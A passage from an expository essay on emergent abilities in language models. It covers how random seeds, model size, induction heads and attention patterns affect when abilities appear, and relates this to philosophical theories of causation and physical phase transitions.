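This procedure is a rough stand-in for training from scratch. Every run inherited the lower layers of the same pre-trained model, and with them most of its knowledge. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a model relearns to use its knowledge on an exam, more than how reliably it acquires that knowledge. Results could vary more with full training, because the seed would affect every layer, or less, because the model would have far more text to help it recover from a bad start.

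The researchers also trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training may account for some of the larger model's reliability. The paper gives the number of runs for the larger model as 80 in one place and 20 in another. If none of 80 runs failed, a failure rate above about 4 per cent would be unlikely, but if there were only 20 runs, the rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

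### Learning the right rule or the wrong one

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of inherited layers by training every model from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements such as "The dog that can swim will bark" into questions. An English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb and asks "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but a model that always moved the first auxiliary would write "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The example questions in the training text fitted both rules, but other sentences in it favoured one rule or the other. The test used only statements for which the two rules produce different questions.

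The researchers compared three-layer and six-layer models, with 80 seeds for each, on text in which 90 per cent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

Greater depth made a model more likely to follow some rule consistently, and the seed affected which rule it followed. A three-layer model was very unlikely to score 100 per cent, but it was also less likely than a six-layer model to get everything wrong. Whether extra depth raises the chance of success therefore depends on whether success means a perfect score or a score well above zero. Changing the training text also had a large effect, although some runs still learned the wrong rule when all of the other sentences favoured the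 right one.

### Why average scores can look stable

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), however, compared 50 Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was generally consistent between seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss.

A benchmark average can be stable across models even if their individual skills vary. Suppose that a benchmark draws equally on 100 separate skills, and that a model has an independent 50 per cent chance of learning each one. Across such models, the benchmark score will have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, although each skill is either present or absent. The Pythia models partly fit this picture. On two science tests, agreement between the individual answers of models of the same size was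 only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested single skills in the same models and found that some small models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten learned it at 160 and at 410 million parameters.

The stability of benchmarks is also weak evidence about abilities beyond the models' reach. On the harder tests, all the Pythia models guessed, so scores could not vary much between seeds. The largest models that van der Wal and colleagues mention in any set of repeated runs have 7 billion parameters, and that set has only ten of them. OpenAI published one GPT-3 model at each size, so nobody can tell from those models how much of the jump in arithmetic at 13 billion parameters was luck.

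### How a steady rise can look like a jump

To see how much luck could matter, suppose a developer can train models of four sizes. In each run, the model either learns to add or fails completely, and the probability of success rises with size.

| Size | Probability of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 90 | 100 |

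The probability never rises by more than 0.3 from one size to the next, but the most common score goes from 0 to 100 between sizes 2 and 3, only because the probability passes one half there.

A developer who trains one model at each size will see a row of successes and failures. The curve shows a clean jump if every model fails up to some size and every larger one succeeds. The chance of each such pattern is the product of four probabilities. For a jump at size 3, sizes 1 and 2 must fail and sizes 3 and 4 must succeed:

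0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.340.

| What the four models show | Probability |
|---|---|
| Clean jump at size 2 | 0.146 |
| Clean jump at size 3 | 0.340 |
| Clean jump at size 4 | 0.227 |
| Success at every size | 0.016 |
| Failure at every size | 0.025 |
| A failure at a larger size than a success | 0.246 |

The first three rows add up to 0.713, so about seven developers in ten would see a clean jump even though the ability's probability rises steadily. If two developers each saw a clean jump, they would place it at different sizes about 63 per cent of the time, even with identical recipes. About a quarter of developers would see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and might conclude that scale had made their models worse.

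Measuring the minimum capacity takes even more runs. At size 1, where one run in ten succeeds, a developer would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues warn against judging what a given size can do from a single model.

The argument shifts where the sudden change occurs but does not entirely remove it. In the addition experiment, the probability of success was zero or nearly zero at the smallest sizes, and successful runs then appeared abruptly. Increasing size could therefore first make success possible and then make it more likely.

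### Why larger networks might succeed more often

One explanation is that a larger network has more chances to start well. Suppose that each unit in a network has a small probability q of starting with parameters that suit the task, and that one such unit is enough. A network with m units then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If q is one in a thousand, this is about 10 per cent for 100 units, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000.

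*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) supports this idea with an experiment on sparse parity. In this task, a network receives a string of bits and must determine whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, without being given which bits count. After training a network with 100 units, the researchers kept the five most important ones, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. These five units learned the task quickly, unlike most groups of five units with random starting values.

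*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found evidence against the simplest version of this account. If training were a random search in which every unit made its own attempt, a network ten times wider should succeed about ten times sooner. The researchers varied the width from one unit to 3 million, with 1,000 runs in each setting, and found no such speed-up. Wider networks did have fewer exceptionally slow runs, which could still explain a higher success rate, because a run that learns too slowly counts as a failure when training stops. Both experiments used small networks on an artificial task, so neither shows why larger language models succeed more reliably.

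### Causes that raise probabilities

In the invented example, going from size 2 to size 3 doubles the chance of success. Size 3 is not sufficient for the ability, because 40 per cent of the models at that size fail. It is not necessary either, because 30 per cent of the models at size 2 succeed. Smoking causes lung cancer without being sufficient or necessary for it, since many smokers never develop the disease and some non-smokers do.

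Probabilistic theories of causation start from such cases. On the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), C is a cause of E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C).

This is the same as saying that ΔP is positive. It is too simple, because a falling barometer also raises the probability of a storm without causing one. Philosophers therefore compare cases in which the other causes of the effect are the same. They call each combination of those causes a background context, and they disagree about how many contexts must show the increase. The eight invented models above, of which only a large transformer trained on sums could add, illustrate the disagreement. The causes other than size are architecture and training text, so there are four contexts.

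| Requirement for C to be a cause | Is large size a cause of addition? |
|---|---|
| Nancy Cartwright: C raises the probability in every context | No, since it makes a difference in only one |
| Brian Skyrms: C raises it in at least one context and lowers it in none | Yes |
| John Dupré: C raises it on average in a representative sample | Yes, by 0.25 if the contexts are equally common |

Cartwright's requirement would exclude many ordinary causes. Dupré imagines a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. If such a gene were discovered, hardly anyone would deny that smoking causes the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a dispute about how best to use the word "cause", because both sides can agree about which factors make a difference in which contexts. On any of these views, size makes a difference to whether the invented models can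 add.

A randomised trial also measures Dupré's average. Assigning patients to a treatment at random makes the other causes of recovery about equally common in both groups. Repeated training runs similarly balance luck across model sizes. Zhao and colleagues trained all their addition models on the same kind of data with the same settings, and drew the starting parameters at random at every size. If favourable starts are more common among the large models, that should be a result of their size, so the higher success rate is good evidence that size is a cause. By the same reasoning, extra width lowered the chance of success over part of the range in the counting task.

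### Whether the seed decides the single case

A critic could reply that probabilities describe groups of models, and that the seed determines what happens to any one model. If two models of size 3 differ only in seed and only one of them can add, the seed explains the difference. Both have the same size, so size is an enabling condition in this comparison. And if size, data, settings and seed together determine the result of a run, the probability of 0.6 only reflects ignorance about which seeds produce a model that can add.

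The critic is right about this comparison and right that a raised probability does not show what caused a single event. Philosophers distinguish general causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causation, as in "Jill's smoking caused her lung cancer". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Suzy has a 50 per cent chance of hitting it, and Billy's throw raises the chance that it breaks to 95 per cent. Suzy hits and Billy misses. Billy's throw made the bottle much more likely to break, but it did not break the bottle. Similarly, a large model might have learned to add even if it had been smaller, so its size may have made no difference.

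Even so, size must make a difference in many individual cases. About 60 of 100 runs succeed at size 3, compared with about 30 of 100 at size 2. However we pair the runs at the two sizes, at most 30 of the 60 successful larger models can have a successful smaller partner, so at least half have a partner that failed. We can't tell which ones from the success rates alone, because runs at different sizes have no natural pairing.

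David Lewis's theory of actual causation does not require pairing runs, because it uses the chance of the event itself. On his account, an event depends causally on an earlier one if its chance would have been much lower without the earlier one. Just before the developer draws a seed, a model of size 4 has a 0.9 chance of learning to add, and a model of size 1 would have had a 0.1 chance. If the larger model learns to add, its ability depends causally on its having size 4 rather than size 1. The step from size 2 to size 3 is less clear, since Lewis does not say how much lower the chance must be. His account also has trouble with cases like Billy's throw, as he acknowledged, and it assumes that the outcome is still a matter of chance when the cause occurs, which is true if the developer chooses the size before drawing the seed.

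Seed and size are both causes by Woodward's criterion, because changing either can change the outcome, but size is the more stable cause. A developer cannot infer from a seed's success at one size whether it will work at another, and there is no known way to recognise a good seed for a new model before training it. Moving from size 2 to size 3 doubles the chance of success even if the developer knows nothing about the seed.

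## Which internal changes produce an ability

If two models differ only in their random seeds and only one can add, their parameters must differ after training in some way that matters for addition. A mechanistic explanation identifies that difference by describing how a specific part of the model, such as the attention patterns of a few heads, helps produce the right answer.

Researchers can test whether one part of a model produces an ability by changing that part directly while keeping the model's size and training text fixed. If the ability appears under one setting of the part and disappears under another, the part is a cause in Woodward's sense. The experiment continues what Mackie called progressive localization, because it singles out one of the many differences between a larger model and a smaller one.

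Berti and colleagues judge reported emergent abilities by a standard of this kind, taken from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. They ask whether a compact internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether intervening on the mechanism changes the model's behaviour, and whether someone who knows the state of the mechanism can predict that behaviour equally well without knowing the individual weights. Nobody has yet applied this standard to most of the 137 abilities in the catalogue. Researchers know much more about a simpler skill, continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

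### Induction heads

Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and a model with an induction head predicts the next word using the two-layer method described above. A head in an earlier layer has recorded in the representation of "sat" that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head therefore puts most of its attention weight on "sat", and the model gives "sat" a high probability. The same two heads then produce "on", "the" and "mat".

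*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by showing a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make that token more probable as the next prediction. Because the sequence is random, the model cannot have memorised it during training and has to find the answer in the prompt.

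Some of the same heads also do less literal kinds of matching. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the corresponding word in the earlier sentence. Another, given a list of phrases labelled by type, attended from "January bird" mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems it put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to many kinds of in-context learning, but there are only a few of them.

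### Coincidence in time and intervention

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with one to 40 layers, each from a single training run. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th token of a text and its lower loss at the 500th. Early in training, this difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose abruptly to about 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct token was about 50 per cent higher at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads.

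The change also affected predictions of individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the change, a small model became much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley". Copying from earlier text would explain this new mistake, whereas a general improvement in the model would not.

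All of this evidence comes from timing. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned at this moment to combine information across layers, which could have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning. The researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of the larger models, so two changes could easily seem to coincide.

They also carried out two kinds of intervention. The first was a small change to the architecture. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, for each earlier token. The researchers let each head mix a token's key with that of the token before it:

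new key of token j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1).

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a change to the transformer architecture that mixes each token's attention key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion that each head learns during training. A single layer can then find the "sat" in an earlier "cat sat" by looking for "cat", which normally takes two layers. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The change added only one parameter per head, or 12 in the one-layer model. However, it might help with more than induction, so the result is strong evidence about what a transformer needs for in-context learning and weaker evidence about what large models actually use.

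In the second intervention, the researchers switched off individual heads in trained models more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Ordinary transformers also have layers that process each token separately. For small models of this kind, the researchers considered the evidence for induction heads as the main mechanism only suggestive. They did not switch off heads in the larger models, where the computation required grows faster than the number of parameters. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rests on correlation and on analogy with small ones.

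Olsson and colleagues report that the final difference in loss was about 0.4 in nearly every model with more than one layer, including the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted every token better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. By this measure, in-context learning appears suddenly during training but does not emerge with model size, because very small models have it too. Brown and colleagues instead measured the score on a task after a few solved examples, which improved with size. If small and large GPT-3 models all had induction heads, the presence of these heads cannot explain why the larger ones learned more from examples. The larger models may have had better induction heads, or other mechanisms that built on them.

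### Grammar with and without grammatical attention

If a trained model loses an ability when part of it is switched off, that doesn't prove it needed the part to learn the ability. It may fail because training adjusted the rest of the model to work with that part. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by intervening during training.

"Sudden Drops in the Loss" studied BERT, some of whose attention heads link grammatically related words. When BERT has to fill in the word "nests", for example, one head might attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". These heads formed abruptly in ordinary training, and soon afterwards the model began to improve on BLiMP, a grammar test. Each BLiMP question has a correct sentence and a slightly different incorrect one, and the model must give the correct sentence the higher score. Guessing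 would get half of the questions right.

To control this kind of attention, the researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalises such attention and a negative λ rewards it. All the models had the same size and architecture. The table shows results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds, with test scores in per cent.

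| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 74 |

Suppressing grammatical attention lowered the grammar score by seven points. This drop seems to come from the loss of the attention itself, not from the suppressed models' poorer prediction of missing words. Models with promoted attention were even worse at that prediction, yet their grammar score was normal.

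Chen and colleagues call this attention necessary for grammatical ability. The table supports the weaker claim that suppressing it impairs that ability, because a score of 67 is still well above chance. They also acknowledge that the suppressed models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the grammar. Increasing this attention did not improve grammatical ability.

The length of the suppression also mattered. Suppressing grammatical attention for 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, although the advantage faded with longer training. After much longer suppression, the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention did not occur, even after the researchers removed the penalty. Training history can therefore affect a model's abilities without any change in its size.

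Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of grammatical attention and performance among ordinary models that differed only in random seed. Someone who compared only finished models might have concluded that this attention was unimportant. The researchers detected its effect by producing models without it, which normal training did not do.

### Fixing parts of a circuit during training

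An induction head depends on several operations, and the model has to learn all of them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated which operations delay the head's formation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer transformers on a task like Chan and colleagues' test of in-context learning. The model was given one example of each of two handwritten characters, with randomly assigned labels, and then had to label another example of one of the two characters.

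For a long time the models got half the answers right, because they had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not how to tell which was correct. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

The researchers repeated the training while holding parts of the calculation at their ideal values from the start. When they gave one first-layer head a perfect pattern of attention to the previous token, the sudden change still occurred and looked much the same. When they supplied everything the first layer contributes, the transition took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The curve became smooth only when they left a single component for the model to learn. They identified three such components:

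- passing information about each token to the next one;
- matching the current token with that information;
- copying the label that follows the match.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why components that improve smoothly alone can produce a jump together. Suppose that the output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and should equal 1. The error is ½(1 − abc)², so training pushes a upwards with a strength of

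(1 − abc) × bc.

If all three numbers are 0.1, the push on a is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the push is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. Each component improves slowly while the others are poor, and all of them speed up as they improve together. The number of parameters stays the same throughout.

The normal model had eight heads in its second layer, but Singh and colleagues found that any one of them could learn the task, though more slowly, when they switched off the other seven throughout training. In this experiment, the extra capacity made the ability appear sooner but was not necessary for it.

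The extra heads also served as backups. Switching off the strongest head in the trained model lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, although that head alone could achieve about 98 per cent accuracy. A researcher who removed one head at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

The task affects how long each component takes to form. Singh and colleagues found that more kinds of character delayed the matching component, while more labels delayed copying. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a minimal version of the problem, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

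### Abilities that appear at random times

These experiments used small models trained for the purpose, or a model that fills in gaps. Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar changes in the 50 Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues had compared, ten at each of five sizes. The models had to supply one token in each of four tasks:

- **Copying.** The prompt repeats a string of numbers but stops before the last one.
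- **Repetition.** The prompt ends with the first part of a word that has already appeared, such as "atten-", and the model must add "tion".
- **Numbered lists.** The model must continue the numbering.
- **Indirect objects.** In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model must choose Mary.

Each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability, and checked that models kept the ability afterwards.

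Models of the same size gained an ability at very different times, and some small ones never gained it. Larger models gained it earlier on average, but size did not guarantee success at every task. Most models of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, could not reliably pick out the indirect object.

The probability of the correct token usually stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that abrupt emergence comes from all-or-nothing scoring, because probability is a continuous measure. But a graph of probability can hide earlier progress. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the loss on that token by 4.6, yet it moves the curve by only about one percentage point. The jump therefore shows that the model's answer changed quickly, but doesn't rule out relevant improvement before it.

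The main experiments used one prompt for each task. The researchers found that the same model could solve different prompts of one type at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise less sharply.

### Patching in a later attention pattern

To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues used patching, which copies an internal state from one model or run into another. They compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it:

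1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They repeated this for every head, selected up to 16 heads with the largest effects, and replaced all their patterns together.

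An attention head's output is S × V, where S contains its attention weights and V contains the information it can take from each token. Patching replaces S with S′, the attention weights from the later checkpoint, so the output becomes S′ × V. V and all the model's parameters still come from the earlier checkpoint.

With these patterns, the earlier checkpoint could do the task, and patching recovered most of the difference in probability between the two checkpoints. Patching more heads had a larger effect, so no single head was responsible. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both. For the sentence about Mary and John, a head that had put much of its weight on "John" now put most of it on "Mary".

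This is much stronger evidence than timing alone. The earlier checkpoint had the same number of parameters and received no further training, yet it gained the ability when the researchers changed only where some of its heads attended. The rest of the model must already have been able to use the right attention pattern.

The researchers chose heads because patching them helped on a particular prompt, so it is not surprising that patching them together also helped on that prompt. The overlap between heads chosen for different prompts is a better sign that the heads perform a general function. In the 410-million-parameter models that solved every copying prompt, two prompts shared an average of 6 heads out of 16, whereas a random choice would give one or two. The overlap ranged from 10 heads with one seed to 2 with another.

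Baherwani and colleagues also left out heads whose attention had shifted towards the first token, a common pattern that is hard to interpret. Many of these heads had ranked among those with the largest effects. The patterns they describe therefore cause the abilities, but are probably not the only internal changes that matter.

The most serious limitation is that the patched pattern came from a model with more training. The checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, and the later model learned where to attend during that training. Patching copies the learned pattern into the earlier model. This shows that the earlier model lacked the pattern, but it cannot show how that model could have acquired it without the additional training.

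### Tasks with a known attention pattern

Researchers do not know the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also invented tasks for which they knew it. In one, the model sees 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each new bit indicates whether three particular bits among the first 16 contain an odd number of ones. The researchers fix these positions before training but do not tell the model which they are.

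A one-layer transformer learned the task in a series of jumps, typically one output bit at a time. During one jump, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the right positions. With a different seed, the model learned the output bits in a different order and at different times.

The team then supplied the correct attention pattern, using a method from earlier work by Gopalani and Hu. They added a bonus to each head's score for the relevant positions so that the head attended to them more. The jumps disappeared and the model learned almost immediately. In a harder version where each answer depended on eight of the 16 bits, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with it finished in under 1,000. The model evidently learned the arithmetic with little difficulty once its heads attended to the right bits.

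Patterns that involve about half the positions were the hardest to learn, which may be because there are so many possible combinations. There are 560 ways to choose three positions from 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 positions from 32. With 32 bits, models almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on just one bit or on all of them.

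The second task used rows of coloured cells. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of up to 256 rules. The model had to work out the rule from the earlier rows. It needed a simple attention pattern, covering three adjacent cells in the previous row, but longer rows made even this pattern much harder to find. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers supplied the pattern, learning began after about 100 steps regardless of row length.

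In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found a similar obstacle in other artificial tasks. Attention patterns were already improving during the long period when performance barely changed, and intervening on attention changed how long that period lasted. An ability that seems to appear suddenly can therefore have developed gradually inside the model.

### More heads, more layers and no attention

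Baherwani and colleagues used the two invented tasks to compare ways of enlarging or redesigning a model. In one set of experiments, they kept the model's width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads. Adding heads makes each one narrower, so the total number of parameters stays the same.

| Change | Number of parameters | Task with bits | Task with coloured cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| More heads, same total width | unchanged | faster learning | helps until the heads become too narrow |
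| More heads, greater total width | larger | lower loss | lower loss |
| More layers | larger | no benefit, or failure | faster learning |

The first row shows that more heads help even without more parameters. Even with 128 heads of width one, the model learned the bits task quickly. The researchers suggest that each head gives the model a separate chance to find a useful pattern. This would help explain why larger language models, which usually have more heads, learn patterns sooner. They did not test this explanation directly.

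Adding layers had opposite effects on the two tasks. One layer was enough to learn the bits task, but models with eight or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. When the coloured cells could follow many different rules, every increase in layers helped. How fast a model finds a pattern therefore depends on where parameters are added, not only on how many there are.

A different architecture can remove much of the difficulty. MLP-Mixer combines information from different positions using weights that stay the same for every input, instead of attention. This suits the bits task because the relevant positions never change. MLP-Mixer learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer. With 32 bits, it made reasonable progress, while the transformer and five other designs made none.

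MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on the coloured cells, probably because it had to learn the three-cell pattern separately for every position. The delay before an ability appears therefore depends on how well the architecture fits the task. A researcher who tested only transformers might mistake a difficulty with attention for one that every network of that size would have.

Earlier training can also make patterns easier to learn. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained models of 160 million parameters on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or changing rows of cells, before training them on text. The models tended to acquire repetition earlier, even after counting the additional tokens, but showed no consistent benefit for numbered lists. The team used only four seeds, too few for a firm conclusion when the time of emergence varies so much.

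### How size and attention patterns fit together

In the Pythia experiments, the attention pattern causes the ability more directly than size does. Changing the pattern produced the ability in a model without changing its size. Size appears to affect how soon and how reliably a model learns the pattern during training.

An invented example shows how this could produce a threshold scale. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters needs 400,000 steps to learn a pattern, one with 200 million needs 200,000, and one with 400 million needs 100,000.

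| Length of training | Smallest model with the ability |
|---|---|
| 143,000 steps | 400 million parameters |
| 250,000 steps | 200 million parameters |
| 500,000 steps | 100 million parameters |

A developer who stopped every run at 143,000 steps, as the Pythia team did, would see the ability emerge at 400 million parameters. The smaller models would lack it only because they learn more slowly. The small Pythia models that failed may also have needed only more training, or they may have settled on another solution and would never have found the pattern.

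The experiments also do not show that size acts only through attention patterns. To test that, researchers would have to give small and large models the same pattern and see whether the difference between them disappeared. Patching did not compare sizes, because the patched patterns came from the same training run as the model that received them. Researchers also could not simply copy every pattern from a large Pythia model into a small one, because the two have different numbers of layers and heads. In the task with coloured cells, supplying the pattern removed the effect of row length on the initial delay, which is good evidence that row length acts through the difficulty of finding the pattern. A similar experiment across model sizes would be the natural next step.

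A model can have the attention pattern without the ability, so the pattern can help explain the ability even though attending to a word in the prompt is part of copying it. Singh and colleagues gave a head the perfect previous-token pattern at the start of training, and the model still could not do the task until it had learned to match and copy. The Pythia checkpoints could use their patched patterns because they had already learned most of what else they needed. An attention pattern is therefore an INUS condition of the ability. It does not screen off the model's weights, because the result also depends on what the other weights do with the information.

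Baherwani and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Their largest model has 410 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the GPT-3 model that began to do three-digit arithmetic. Each of their tasks requires only one correct token, whereas a sum requires several and step-by-step reasoning may require hundreds. An attention pattern can direct a model to a name in the prompt, but it cannot supply a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the parameters. Size may therefore matter on an exam like MMLU because it affects how much a model can store as well as how quickly it learns where to attend.

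## How theories of sudden change explain the role of scale

Several theories of emergent abilities borrow concepts from the physics of abrupt changes, such as water freezing or iron becoming magnetic. They are meant to explain why an ability appears at one scale and not at another, but they differ on the role of scale.

### Temperature, magnetisation and interactions

Iron has no magnetisation of its own above about 770 °C, but below that temperature it can become a permanent magnet. Temperature is the control variable, the quantity an experimenter adjusts. Magnetisation is the order parameter, a measure of the structure that forms, here the alignment of the atoms' tiny magnets. Cooling has this effect because neighbouring iron atoms interact in a way that favours alignment. Copper atoms do not, so cooling copper never turns it into a permanent magnet.

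McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, gives the example of diamond and graphite, which both consist of carbon atoms and differ only in how those atoms interact. Diamond is hard and transparent, while graphite is soft and black. In Cheng and Novick's terms, interactions are the cause when someone compares diamond with graphite, or iron with copper, but an enabling condition when someone heats and cools a single piece of iron.

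A scaling curve puts scale on the horizontal axis, where a physicist might put temperature. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that this comparison is misleading. He says that abrupt changes in physics require a huge number of interacting parts but depend on a critical quantity such as temperature, not on the number of parts. For example, making a block of iron larger does not make it magnetic.

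Physicists sometimes do use the number of parts as a control variable, so the objection is not decisive. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, mention adding molecules to a medium or links to a network. Their own objection is that temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to a vast body of interdependent text, parameters that training adjusts individually, or both.

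Temperature, like scale, is a summary, in its case of the motion of many atoms. It works as a control variable because, once an experimenter knows the temperature of a piece of iron, the details of that motion barely improve a prediction of its magnetisation. Knowing the number of training tokens does not make the content of the text irrelevant in the same way, because two equally large bodies of text can produce models with different abilities. Scale therefore resembles temperature only within a model family, where the recipe stays the same.

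### Skills learned in order of frequency

Pre-training loss falls smoothly with scale even though some abilities appear suddenly. To reconcile these facts, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. A unit may be a fact or a skill, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used units first. The share of predictions that use the unit of rank k is

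p(k) ∝ 1/k^(α+1),

where rank 1 is the most frequent and α is a positive constant.

Suppose that each missing skill adds the same amount of error whenever the text calls for it. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an excess loss, above the lowest possible value, in proportion to the combined frequency of all the others. This is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for n = N/C skills, so

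excess loss ∝ (C/N)^α.

The loss curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps. A skill of rank k appears abruptly when the model reaches C × k parameters.

In a hypothetical case where each skill needs a million parameters, a skill ranked 1,000th appears at 10⁹ parameters. If a developer changes the mixture of training text so that the skill rises to rank 100, its threshold falls to 10⁸ parameters.

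| Training mixture | Rank of the skill | Threshold scale | Model with 10⁸ parameters | Model with 10⁹ parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 10⁹ | lacks the skill | has the skill |
| Changed | 100 | 10⁸ | has the skill | has the skill |

With the original mixture, whether a model has the skill depends on its size, while among models with 10⁸ parameters it depends on the mixture. To move the skill from rank 1,000 to rank 100, the new mixture has to contain it about 12 times as often (10^1.083) at α = 0.083, a value that Michaud and colleagues measured in language models.

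If the developer made this skill the most frequent of all, a model with only a million parameters could learn it. The minimum capacity needed for the skill is therefore C, its size, while the threshold scale also includes room for everything the network learns first. In this theory, a threshold of 10⁹ parameters is a very poor measure of a skill's difficulty.

Data sets a separate limit. The theory assumes that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill, so the number of training examples D must satisfy

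D × p(k) ≥ τ.

If one training example in 20,000 uses the skill and the network needs 1,000 such examples to learn it, the total number of training examples, D, must be at least 20 million. With only 10 million, the network would not learn the skill however many parameters it had.

The theory also explains why some test scores jump and others rise gradually. If a test draws equally on ten skills ranked 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, its score in the original example rises by a tenth with every additional 100 million parameters. If the skills are instead ranked 991 to 1,000, the whole rise happens between 991 million and 1 billion parameters.

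### Tests of the frequency theory

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that fitted its assumptions. They combined 500 versions of the sparse parity task described above. In each version, the answer depended on three of 100 bits, and the network received a signal indicating which version applied. The versions' frequencies followed the power law, with α = 0.4.

The researchers varied the width of a small network from 10 to 500 units. For each version of the task, networks below a rough size failed and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss fell smoothly. Networks mostly learned the frequent versions first. Varying the amount of data gave similar results with less noise, perhaps because the networks in that experiment started with the same parameters. These experiments show that the proposed mechanism can produce both a smooth fall in loss and sudden abilities,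 but they don't show that language has the structure the mechanism requires.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp curve can count as evidence of one skill and a gradual curve as evidence of many.

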